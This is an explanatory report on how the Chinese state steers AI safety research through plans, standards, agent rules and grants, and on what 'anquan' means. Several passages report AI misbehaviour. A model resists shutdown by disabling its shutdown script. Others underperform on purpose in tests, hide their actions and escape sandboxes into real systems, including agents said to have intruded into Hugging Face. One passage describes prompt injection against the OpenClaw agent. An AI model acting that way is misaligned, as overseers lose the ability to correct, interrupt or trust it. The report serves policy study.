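# Chinese State Direction of AI Safety Research, and Safety Contacts Between Chinese and US AI Companies

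## What does "AI safety" mean in China, and who are the actors?

The Chinese state steers much of the country's artificial intelligence (AI) research through plans, funding, laboratories and rules. Since 2024, officials have included safety in these more often and in more specific terms. Chinese companies compete with a handful of US companies to build the most capable AI models, and the two groups have had only a few contacts about the dangers of these models. Judging either development requires knowing what Chinese officials and engineers mean by "safety". The Chinese word for safety also means security, which makes this harder.

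### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually distinguish AI safety, which protects people from harm that an AI system causes by accident or through misuse, from AI security, which protects the system itself from attackers. In Chinese politics, *anquan* also covers the security of the state and the Communist Party's control over what citizens read. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) uses "safety/security" wherever the context leaves the meaning open. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, notes that senior leaders spoke for years of keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". They seem to have had national security and sovereign control over the technology in mind, rather than how the systems themselves behaved.

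A March 2025 standard from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, illustrates the political meaning of AI safety. According to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and censorship, developers must guard their models against 31 "safety and security risks". The first on the list are violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and endangering national security. Developers then write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, put them to the model, and update the bank at least once a month. One set of sample questions, which a body involved in drafting the standard helped to write, treats the democratisation of Taiwan as a threat to national unity. When the China Media Project asked a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI about that subject, the model replied that "there is no such thing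 as a 'democratization process' in Taiwan".

Such lists also cover non-political harms. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of an earlier draft, notes that the draft covers bullying, hate speech and copyright infringement as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.) A company cannot legally launch a model in China without filing it with the CAC and meeting the agency's standards, so every developer with a public product has to do this kind of anquan work.

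Another concern is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop it. In April 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank that also tests AI products, published the first results of a benchmark (a fixed set of tests) that touched on this. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the US and British AI safety institutes, reports that CAICT checked the models' answers for "anti-human inclinations" and "appeals for rights". Another translator renders the second phrase as "appeal for power", which differs slightly in meaning. Under either translation, the test seems to measure how a model talks rather than what it can do. Chinese researchers have since studied loss of control more directly. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks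 on its own, is hard to switch off if it can spread copies of itself to other machines, and the newsletter AI Safety in China lists a paper that tries to quantify the risk that an agent will copy itself.

Both the 2,000 questions and the self-copying experiment are anquan research, so a total for "AI safety" spending, papers or tests can include either or both. CAICT's benchmark shows how such totals can mislead. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, has followed it in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The first edition had the items on power and hostility to humans. The May 2025 update kept the same label but reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact. A count of "models tested for safety" would have shown steady activity even though the published results no longer covered loss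 of control.

FlagEval, a testing platform from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, combines political and security checks in its "safety and values" category. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, testers check whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" and whether it produces text that would help with a cyberattack. Because the category covers both, a foreign reader could learn very little from a single score for it.

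Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, saw a "surprising consensus" with foreign developers in a pledge on AI anquan that the main Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. The China Media Project objects that 10 of the 17 signatories contributed to the CAC's content standard, and so probably understood the word in the Party's sense. This shows that the companies knew the political meaning well, but not that it was the only meaning they intended. The surrounding text is usually a better guide to the meaning than the word itself. When the Party leadership called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI anquan, Sheehan pointed out that the phrase appeared in a passage on public safety, near food, drugs and biosafety, and that a separate section covered AI-generated content.

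Some of the techniques carry over, too. A company that knows how to filter political dissent out of its training data can use the same methods to remove instructions for making a pathogen. Such filtering does much less against an agent that evades its overseers, so the narrower term "frontier AI safety" is useful. It means work on severe risks from the most capable general models: help with weapons or cyberattacks, deception of testers, and loss of control.

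### State direction, and who does the directing

State direction is the steering of research by the state, whether or not anyone gives an order. It has five main instruments:

- Plans set national goals, which ministries, provinces and cities turn into programmes of their own.
- Grants pay researchers to work on chosen topics.
- State laboratories employ researchers, build models and test them.
- Standards and rules fix what developers should or must do, and some of them decide who may sell a product.
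- Leaders' statements show officials and companies what the leadership cares about.

The last of these deserves attention, even though it may look weak. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, call AI+, the leadership's campaign to spread AI through the economy, "a policy meme". Local governments and industry were already mobilising resources behind it, although at that stage it had no detailed plan and gave no ministry a defined task. A phrase from the top can also draw resources to a line of research, provided that people below can tell what it means. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping spoke publicly of "loss of control" over AI, the first time he is known to have done so. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, cautions that it is still unclear whether China's leaders worry about the same risks as the international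 AI safety community.

The state is also several organisations, which compete to lead on AI. The CAC is in the strongest position because it reviews generative AI products before companies can offer them to the public. It is also the country's main online censor, which largely explains why the binding rules deal mostly with content. By Singer and Sheehan's count, companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

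Three other central bodies are also important. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) coordinated the 2017 national AI plan and funded research, but it has since lost influence to the CAC. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy, and its interest is growth. When seven agencies issued China's rules on generative AI in 2023, the NDRC signed second, after the CAC, and the order of signatures is a fair measure of rank in Chinese government. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology industry and is CAICT's parent body.

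CAICT has tested AI products for outside companies since 2018 and runs an industry alliance. This gives it influence over firms even though no law requires them to follow its advice. The other main technical body is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the CAC. It publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks ranging from political content to loss of control, along with countermeasures. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect Chinese officials to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than their US counterparts would.

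Two state-backed laboratories do a good deal of the research. Shanghai AI Lab exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry. Safety is not its stated purpose, but Sheehan ranks it among the country's most prolific producers of technical safety work. One of its benchmarks, SALAD-Bench, covers toxic language and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), jointly funded by the city of Beijing and MOST, builds large models and runs FlagEval. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, its biggest contribution to safety is probably bringing Chinese and foreign scientists together. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network formed in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

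### The companies and their models

The main US developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The Chinese field is more crowded. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in the country, but a much smaller group of developers works near the frontier. Alibaba (Qwen), Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance (the developer of TikTok) are large technology companies that also build AI. DeepSeek (which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) are younger and specialise in AI.

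All eight companies are private in the sense that none is state-owned, although Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu are publicly traded. The state still influences them. During the crackdown on technology firms that began in 2020, state entities took board seats in some of them, and Singer and Sheehan cite reports that provincial officials now screen investors before they can meet DeepSeek's leadership. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gets the balance about right when it says that Chinese companies work under "constraints and prods from the party-state" but that bureaucrats in Beijing do not fully control them. A safety measure at a Chinese company may therefore come from an official's hint, from the company's own judgement or from customers, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

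Most of the leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) observes that openness has won Chinese firms users and trust around the world but cost them some revenue. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the developers also argue that openness helps safety, because cybersecurity teams can inspect the models and adapt them for defence. But a flaw in an open-weight model passes into every product built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own ends. Chinese standards experts named both dangers in the 2025 edition of the TC260 framework. Developers also cannot recall weights once people have copied them.

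Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, which can pass on some of the second model's abilities. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap models from large ones. US companies have accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models without permission.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can materially help with a seriously harmful task or carry it out by itself. Testers might ask for the missing steps in a weapons recipe, or put the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and see whether it escapes. During cybersecurity testing, the US firm Frontier Security found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its sandbox, The Korea Times reports. Developers of open-weight models need to act on such results before they release the weights, because afterward it is too late. Zhipu said in August 2026 that its GLM-5.3 model had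 beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Zhipu then temporarily withheld the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

### Three kinds of talks

Diplomats sort international talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, and Track 2 talks include only private experts.

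The US and Chinese governments held official (Track 1) talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The US sent technical specialists to discuss safety, while the Chinese delegation consisted more of foreign-policy officials with other priorities. Singer and Sheehan say the talks stalled. Unofficial (Track 2) dialogues have been more active. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing had held ten rounds of their dialogue on AI and international security by mid-2024, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, mainly from China and Western countries.

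A private meeting between two companies' safety teams would also fall under Track 2. Unlike professors, company staff can change how a model is trained and tested. But professors in China may have better access to government. Sheehan notes that senior Chinese academics have more influence on policy than their US peers, while Chinese business leaders have less desire and less freedom than American ones to shape the public debate.

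The remaining questions are whether the Chinese state moves research toward safety, in the narrower sense of severe risks from the most capable models, and whether Chinese and US AI companies deal with each other on those risks.

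## How does the Chinese state steer research toward safety?

An instruction on AI safety reaches a Chinese laboratory in stages. A leader uses a phrase in a speech, planners write it into a national plan, and ministries add it to their work programmes. Standards bodies then turn it into technical documents, or funding agencies turn it into calls for proposals, and researchers take up projects that fit. Ng's *AI Policy in China* sorts Chinese policies by how binding they are, from regulations to voluntary standards. (Ng works at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance.) Most of what the state has produced on severe AI risks since 2024 is closer to the voluntary end.

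| Step | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's statement | Xi's remarks to the Politburo, April 2025 | Signals priorities to officials; creates no legal duty for developers |
| Five-Year Plan | 15th Plan, 2026–2030 | Guides ministries and provinces; does not regulate laboratories directly |
| Ministry work plan | NDRC report, March 2026 | Commits the ministry to a task |
| Technical guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework | Voluntary, though regulators may use it as a yardstick |
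| National standard | Agent-safety standard, still in drafting | Binds companies if mandatory; otherwise advisory |
| Regulation | Ethics-review measures, April 2026 | Binds universities, institutes and companies |

### From a speech to a laboratory

The phrase "emergency response" to AI accidents appears at nearly every stage of the policy process. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan* without describing the system. Xi was more specific in April 2025. He spoke to a study session of the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials, about monitoring AI risks, warning of them early and responding to emergencies. By September 2025 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, had published a guide that set out procedures for AI emergency response, though AI Safety in China notes that it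 mentions frontier risks only briefly.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that the same tasks appeared in the Plan in March 2026, in wording that closely mirrors Xi's. TC260 had already published its guide by then, so the stages do not always happen in order. A body that learns what the leadership wants can act on it before a formal plan is issued.

Five-Year Plans influence ministries' budgets and what officials think will earn them credit. The 14th Plan (2021–2025) had one brief line on safety, about "accelerating AI safety technology innovation". The 15th has much more, across several sections. It includes risk management over an AI system's full lifecycle, from development to use, and promises stronger security assessments, a firmer system for registering algorithms, and better laws and ethics guidelines.

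The old line was about inventing safety technology, but most of the new material is about administration, such as registration, monitoring and incident response. A ministry could carry out all of it without funding any experiments on why models deceive their testers.

The Plan also names very few risks. Concordia AI found only three concrete examples: data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. It reasonably considers the general wording sensible for a five-year document, but such wording leaves the choice of research topic to people at lower levels. For example, a laboratory director could satisfy the Plan by developing a better deepfake detector.

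Ministries restate the Plan in their own annual reports. In 2025 the NDRC, the economic planner, wrote of "integrating safety and ethics into AI R&D and applications". Its 2026 report calls for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks. The 2026 wording is slightly more specific about the mechanism but no longer mentions R&D. Premier Li Qiang's 2026 work report to the legislature called for "improving AI governance", the first time such language had appeared in the premier's annual report.

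Officials can also use similar phrases to mean different things. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. His wording resembles the NDRC's framework, but one of his worries was that advanced US models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. A laboratory that followed Chen's priorities would work on defending networks, which is useful but quite different from studying whether a Chinese model will obey its operators.

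TC260 then decides which standards to write. In January 2025 it published a list of the standards needed to implement the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The first national AI security standards, finished later that year, addressed current harms but not emerging frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. In March 2026 TC260 set up WG9, a working group solely for AI safety. A group that also handled quantum computing had previously done most of this work.

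Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the priorities that TC260 published for 2026. They include agent safety, "guardrails" (controls that block harmful inputs or actions), risk grading for AI applications, and personal data protection. Only the first two come close to frontier safety. However, WG9's chair, Shanghai AI Lab director Zhou Bowen, asked members at the group's first meeting to anticipate frontier risks. His four vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre that tests IT security. Concordia AI has since joined WG9, so it now writes about the group as a participant as well as an observer.

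Zhou's appointment also suggests that influence runs both ways between the state and laboratories. The head of a laboratory that does safety research now helps decide which safety standards the country writes, and his staff will have a fair idea of which standards are coming. Shanghai AI Lab recently published AgentDoG, a system that monitors AI agents and diagnoses why they went wrong. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) places it among many Chinese papers that accompanied the new attention to agent security, but does not trace it to any order. To some extent, the laboratory probably responded to official priorities and officials probably picked up on what researchers were already doing.

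One recent set of rules binds researchers directly. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions finalised measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. A committee must review a project before it goes ahead, and certain high-risk projects need a further review by outside experts. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text drops that qualifier. Much still depends on supporting standards that CAICT and another state institute plan to write, including how reviewers should assess risk. The committees can delay or change a dangerous project, but they cannot make anyone start a safety project.

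### Three versions of the safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the best record of how official thinking about loss of control has changed. TC260 has published a version every September since 2024.

Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 9 September 2024. TC260 wrote it to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal China had launched the year before, according to the introduction to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. TC260 treated loss of control as a distant possibility, writing that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control.

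In version 2.0, of 15 September 2025, the drafters added a warning that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and only then acquire resources, replicate and seek power. They also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that this version also discussed catastrophic risks in more depth and replaced a vague passage on employment with a fuller one. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reports that the government wrote it with research organisations and leading companies. The wording therefore probably reflects some of what developers were willing to accept.

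The biggest change came on 14 September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) moves part of the problem from the future into the present. In its section on the safety of models, a few lines below the familiar entry on hallucination, the drafters now list models that break rules to finish a task, take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports:

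- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script.
- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some exploited flaws in their test environment to get out of it and broke into real outside systems, all to improve their scores.

TC260 names no company, but its last example fits the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that had escaped from OpenAI. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust. Describing such behaviour is far more useful to researchers than warning about self-awareness, because a laboratory can measure whether a model disables a shutdown script.

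The preface to version 3.0 has another new theme, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up progress by helping to build better AI systems. The drafters say that AI already shows signs of this, and they call for vigilance in case people can no longer predict or control its speed and direction. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, reports that Zheng Nanning, the scientist who had briefed the Politburo that April, had already warned there of losing control through recursive self-improvement. Whether he made the same point to the Politburo is unknown.

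The framework remains as broad as the word *anquan*. The risks in version 3.0 include foreign export controls, which could cut off China's supply of chips and software, and training data that leads a model to produce illegal information. The framework is also even-handed about openness, at least on paper. It covers the familiar dangers of open models, but also notes that outsiders can hardly check the safeguards of closed ones.

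The framework is voluntary. TC260 presented version 1.0 as "essential technical guidance" (China Daily, 2024). In a state television interview about version 3.0, excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng said that the framework is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark, and that regulators may follow it when they oversee AI products. This suits the CAC, which guides TC260's work on the framework. After version 2.0, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that the CAC had been in no hurry to issue new binding laws after its rules on generative AI, and that the yearly updates preserved its influence in the meantime. Annual guidance can also keep up with the technology better than a statute can.

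At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi asked for close attention to both the "intrinsic" and the "derivative" risks of AI. Both terms are categories in TC260's framework. Intrinsic risks come from flaws in the technology itself, and derivative risks come from its wider effects on society. Wen says that version 2.0 added derivative risks to the framework, ten months before the speech. Xi also said that AI should "always remain under human control". The industry minister had used much the same language in March, and version 3.0 contains the phrase too. This overlap suggests that speechwriters and standards drafters read each other's work.

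It is less clear what Chinese leaders mean by "loss of control" over AI. Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 that humanity could lose control of AI if governments delay regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an AI-generated summary that lists this risk alongside job losses and ethical lapses. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the phrase as applied to AI in the Chinese literature. It distinguishes two senses of the general term: a system does not behave as people intend, or people can no longer manage it. A hallucinating chatbot fits the first sense, so even this phrase leaves researchers a lot of room in choosing what to study. In October, the Commerce Ministry also cited human control of AI as one reason for its draft export controls, according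 to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

### Rules for AI agents

General principles have come closest to becoming firm requirements for AI agents, largely because of OpenClaw, an agent that spread quickly in China early in 2026. On 5 February, the industry ministry warned through its database of software flaws that some versions were risky. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team described how hidden instructions on a web page could trick OpenClaw into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security followed with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which soon became a popular topic on Chinese social media. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software. Concordia AI notes that Chinese bodies were already drafting agent standards, but expects the episode to speed up that work considerably.

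In May, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry jointly issued a document on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning (tampering with the data a system learns from or relies on) and ordinary software vulnerabilities. Under the document, developers should get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering afterward. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and should have the final say. The Reuters report in The Straits Times calls the document guidelines but also says that it "requires" these things, so its legal force is uncertain. Developers cannot get better at interrupting agents without some technical work, so this is one of the clearer cases of the state steering researchers toward a control problem.

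TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents. The report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and matches 11 threats to countermeasures. The countermeasures mostly deal with everyday failures such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but a few go further, for example by limiting an agent's autonomy or letting people intervene in a running system. The report proposes eight new standards, six of them within one to two years. The first on the list is a basic security framework for agents.

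In September 2026 Reuters reported that China had begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Chinese law requires companies to meet mandatory standards but not recommended ones, so this would be stronger than the framework. In the version of the report published by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. Its effect on frontier safety will depend on which tests it requires. If companies have to show that their agents stop when told to, even in the middle of a task, every company that sells an agent will need staff who can build and check that ability. Ordinary cybersecurity staff can handle a standard that covers only passwords, permissions and data leaks.

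The regulator seems to be considering the harder safety problems. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their sandboxes and attack real systems.

### Laws and standards still to come

Legislation has moved more slowly. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a clause on AI, but *AI Safety in China* found no new legal requirements in it. The legislature's 2026 work report promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI. In April, two articles in state media argued against a single national AI law, one on the ground that conditions were "not ripe". A month later, Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, listed comprehensive AI legislation among the year's priorities, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). He said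 its purpose was the sound development of AI.

In two unofficial proposals, legal scholars have tried to get severe risks covered by an eventual AI law. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers of foundation models, the large general models that other products run on, to monitor for and prevent catastrophes that a loss of technical control could cause. Scholars at Nanjing University have proposed a 13-page law that would leave the details to later regulations.

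The latest indication of the government's plans came on 3 November 2026, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said that the NDRC would speed up legislation and develop safety standards and ethical guidance for the whole AI lifecycle. According to the most detailed report, Báo Mới's Vietnamese *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, developers would have to manage risks more strictly and be open about safety hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities. In return, they would get transition periods and "sandboxes" for each industry, which are legal arrangements that let companies experiment under supervision. Officials would review the rules regularly and change those that no longer work.

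Compulsory disclosure of incidents could help researchers a great deal, since they need to know how real systems fail. So far it has only been announced, and Báo Mới gives no date for it. Sina's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标准* (2026) reports that at the same press conference Wang mentioned the year's AI safety incidents and said a Chinese model had recently helped deal with an international one. He was probably referring to Hugging Face's use of a Zhipu AI model to analyse the July intrusion.

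Regulators can also weaken binding rules before they take effect. When the CAC and four other agencies finalised their regulation on AI companions in April 2026, they removed a requirement that a person take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user has suicidal thoughts. Providers now have to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. But the agencies tightened protections for children and banned virtual partners for minors. Concordia AI had expected the agencies to drop requirements that industry would struggle to meet at scale. The requirements in the agent standard could be weakened in the same way.

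### Direction or encouragement?

Strict state direction would require an order fixing how much of a research budget, staff or computing power goes to safety. The measures that Concordia AI describes in the 15th Plan include no such order. The ethics measures require committees, and the May policy on agents asks for better abilities without setting an amount of work, at least as Reuters describes it. Officials do use numbers for growth. At the March 2026 legislative session, the NDRC's minister cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030. State grants do fund safety research, but they pay people who apply and do not oblige anyone else to do it.

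A sceptic could go further and argue, with much evidence, that the Plan is mainly about getting AI used throughout the economy, with safety attached. By Concordia AI's reading, the 14th Plan treated AI as frontier science, while the 15th concentrates on productive use and takes many phrases almost word for word from the AI+ policy of August 2025. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on safety governance, opens by describing AI+ as a "flywheel" in which innovation and application drive each other, and presents safety as the core that the flywheel needs for lasting growth. Even version 3.0 of TC260's safety framework calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

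The sceptic is right about the order of priorities, but the campaign to spread AI also gives officials a practical reason to care whether people can control it. Agents that ignore their operators will do serious damage in the factories, hospitals and banks where the government wants to use them, which makes the May policy on agents easy to understand. The incentive is weaker for dangers that do not hinder adoption. A model that can help someone design a pathogen may also be an excellent office assistant, and a company could deploy it widely without ever encountering the problem.

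The government can give much more specific direction when it has settled on what it wants, as it has on employment. The 15th Plan discusses AI's effect on jobs in many sections. By early November 2026, about eight months later, the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued an 18-point plan on the subject, which Rai (2026) describes in detail in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* The plan asks for employment-risk assessments of some AI projects and encourages companies to warn workers in advance. Much of it is also soft, but it tells officials and employers fairly exactly what to do. The State Council has issued no comparable document on severe AI risks, for which there is only the NDRC's promise of future standards.

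A likely explanation comes from a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, who says that AI safety has risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, but that the leadership had not made up its mind about it, at least before Anthropic's Mythos appeared. Framework 3.0 suggests that the technical bodies have since moved somewhat ahead of the politicians. They have described, in an official document, a model that disables its own shutdown script, but they have no authority to order a laboratory to research how to prevent this.

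## How much money goes to safety research, and who receives it?

The Chinese state funds some AI safety research, though this does not mean that it ordered the work. The sums that funders have published are small, and nobody can calculate a national total from them. Most of the money goes to professors and state laboratories that also do a lot of other work. Private donors, who support many independent safety groups in the US and Britain, give very little in China.

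### Public grants

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which funds basic research, took applications in January 2024 for a programme on generative AI. According to its guide for applicants, it planned to fund six one-year projects at 500,000 yuan each. One of the six topics was alignment, which means getting a model to act on human intentions and values. The NSFC wanted alignment methods that still work in new situations and under deliberate attack. Another topic, automatic evaluation, included harmlessness among the qualities to measure, along with factual accuracy and the handling of long documents. If each topic got one project, alignment received 500,000 yuan (about $70,000 at 7 yuan to the dollar), which would pay a few graduate students but buy very little computing power.

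The NSFC's next call was much larger. In December 2024 it invited proposals on data science and AI, with 35 million yuan for 10 to 15 projects over two years. The guide to that call has 12 topics, three of them under the heading "AI governance and safety":

- Testing the risks of AI agents, from how a single agent perceives and plans to how several agents work together.
- The "intrinsic safety and controllability" of models, including why they are vulnerable and how to detect and correct abnormal behaviour.
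- Recognising AI-generated content and aligning models with values and ethics, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

The NSFC set no separate sum for these topics. If it divided the money evenly among all 12, these would receive 8.75 million yuan (about $1.2 million) over two years. Only part of that would go to frontier safety. The topic on controllability also covers watermarks that protect a model's copyright, and a researcher could spend much of the grant on those.

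The science ministry, MOST, has spent far more on *anquan* in a different sense. It budgeted 375 million yuan for 25 tasks in its 2023 call on "social governance and smart society". That programme supports the "Safe China" campaign and covers subjects including technology for public security and the courts. In the national cybersecurity programme, *anquan* has another meaning. In the programme's third call for proposals, the organisers ask for power and police networks that can survive an attack by another state, and want researchers to show they can restore 10 terabytes of data within 30 minutes.

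| Call | Planned sum | Projects | Where safety comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOST, social governance, 2023 | 375 million yuan | 25 tasks, up to five years | Mainly as public security |
| NSFC, generative AI, January 2024 | 3 million yuan | 6, for one year | 1 of 6 topics |
| NSFC, data science and AI, December 2024 | 35 million yuan | 10–15, for two years | 3 of 12 topics |

Other programmes fund related work. Under a long-running NSFC programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI, researchers study why deep learning models are hard to interpret and easily misled by unusual inputs. Progress on either problem could help safety a great deal. For example, testers who can read a model's internal workings are more likely to detect deception. But the programme's stated purpose, according to the NSFC's guide to this year's projects, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), is to support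 China's leading position in international scientific competition. Under the 2025 edition, which CSET translated as *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, the programme also funds new uses of AI in physics, biology and materials science. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German think tank on China, found a similar emphasis in a recent NSFC call. According to the University of Marburg's summary of her analysis, *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026), many of the projects apply generative AI to fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing, and the individual grants are fairly modest, so modest grants are not unique to safety research.

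The government also runs a "major project" on new-generation AI, which aims to make China the world leader in the field. The guide to the first call of 2026, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, sets six two-year tasks in four research directions. The first task is to build AI agents that form scientific hypotheses and design experiments. It also requires the larger system that directs these agents to run them safely. Outsiders would struggle to work out the budget, because NYU Shanghai's notice of the call (2026) gives detailed eligibility rules but no sum, and it refers applicants to a login for the full guide.

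City governments have supported safety too, mostly as part of their plans for large models. By the end of 2023, Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu all had measures to promote such models or artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks). Some of these measures call for alignment research, and Beijing's call for safety benchmarks, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). Shanghai's city government set up a laboratory for AI safety and governance in July 2024, and Beijing's did the same in September. No budget for either has come to light. At the end of 2024, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported no news of any activity at the Shanghai laboratory since its founding.

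In January 2024 Sixth Tone, citing Concordia AI, reported that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research. It raised the possibility that a grant programme for generative AI safety, announced the month before, might change this. If this was the NSFC's programme of six small grants, it was not a major investment. The 35 million yuan call later that year was larger, but one quarter of it is still small relative to China's research budget.

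### Why there is no total

Because *anquan* has a double meaning, any total depends on how the term is interpreted. For the three calls in the table, a strict count would include only the alignment topic in the first NSFC call and the three safety topics in the second, which comes to about 9 million yuan assuming an even split. Searching for *anquan* and adding the whole MOST programme would give about 384 million yuan, some 40 times as much.

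State laboratories are a bigger gap in the spending data. They do not report safety budgets separately, and their staff often work on both safety and capabilities (what a model can do). Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it a better product, and the same computers run both kinds of experiment, so an accountant could split the costs in several defensible ways.

A call for proposals also does not show what the funder finally paid or whether every topic drew good applications. Finally, some safety research has no grant. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who studies how to interpret AI models, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because he could not find enough funding. He said many researchers relied on "self-motivation or voluntary investment of their time and effort". His university pays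 for the time he spends on safety, but that spending does not appear in any safety budget.

### The recipients

Shanghai AI Lab is probably the largest single recipient of safety funding. It has a dedicated programme on safe and trustworthy AI, and this year it released a safety platform called Shu'an. About a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research come from the lab, according to an October 2026 ChinaTalk article on Chinese AI safety funding. The lab also builds the InternLM family of models, so its safety researchers have ready access to large models but must compete for money and computing power with the teams improving them.

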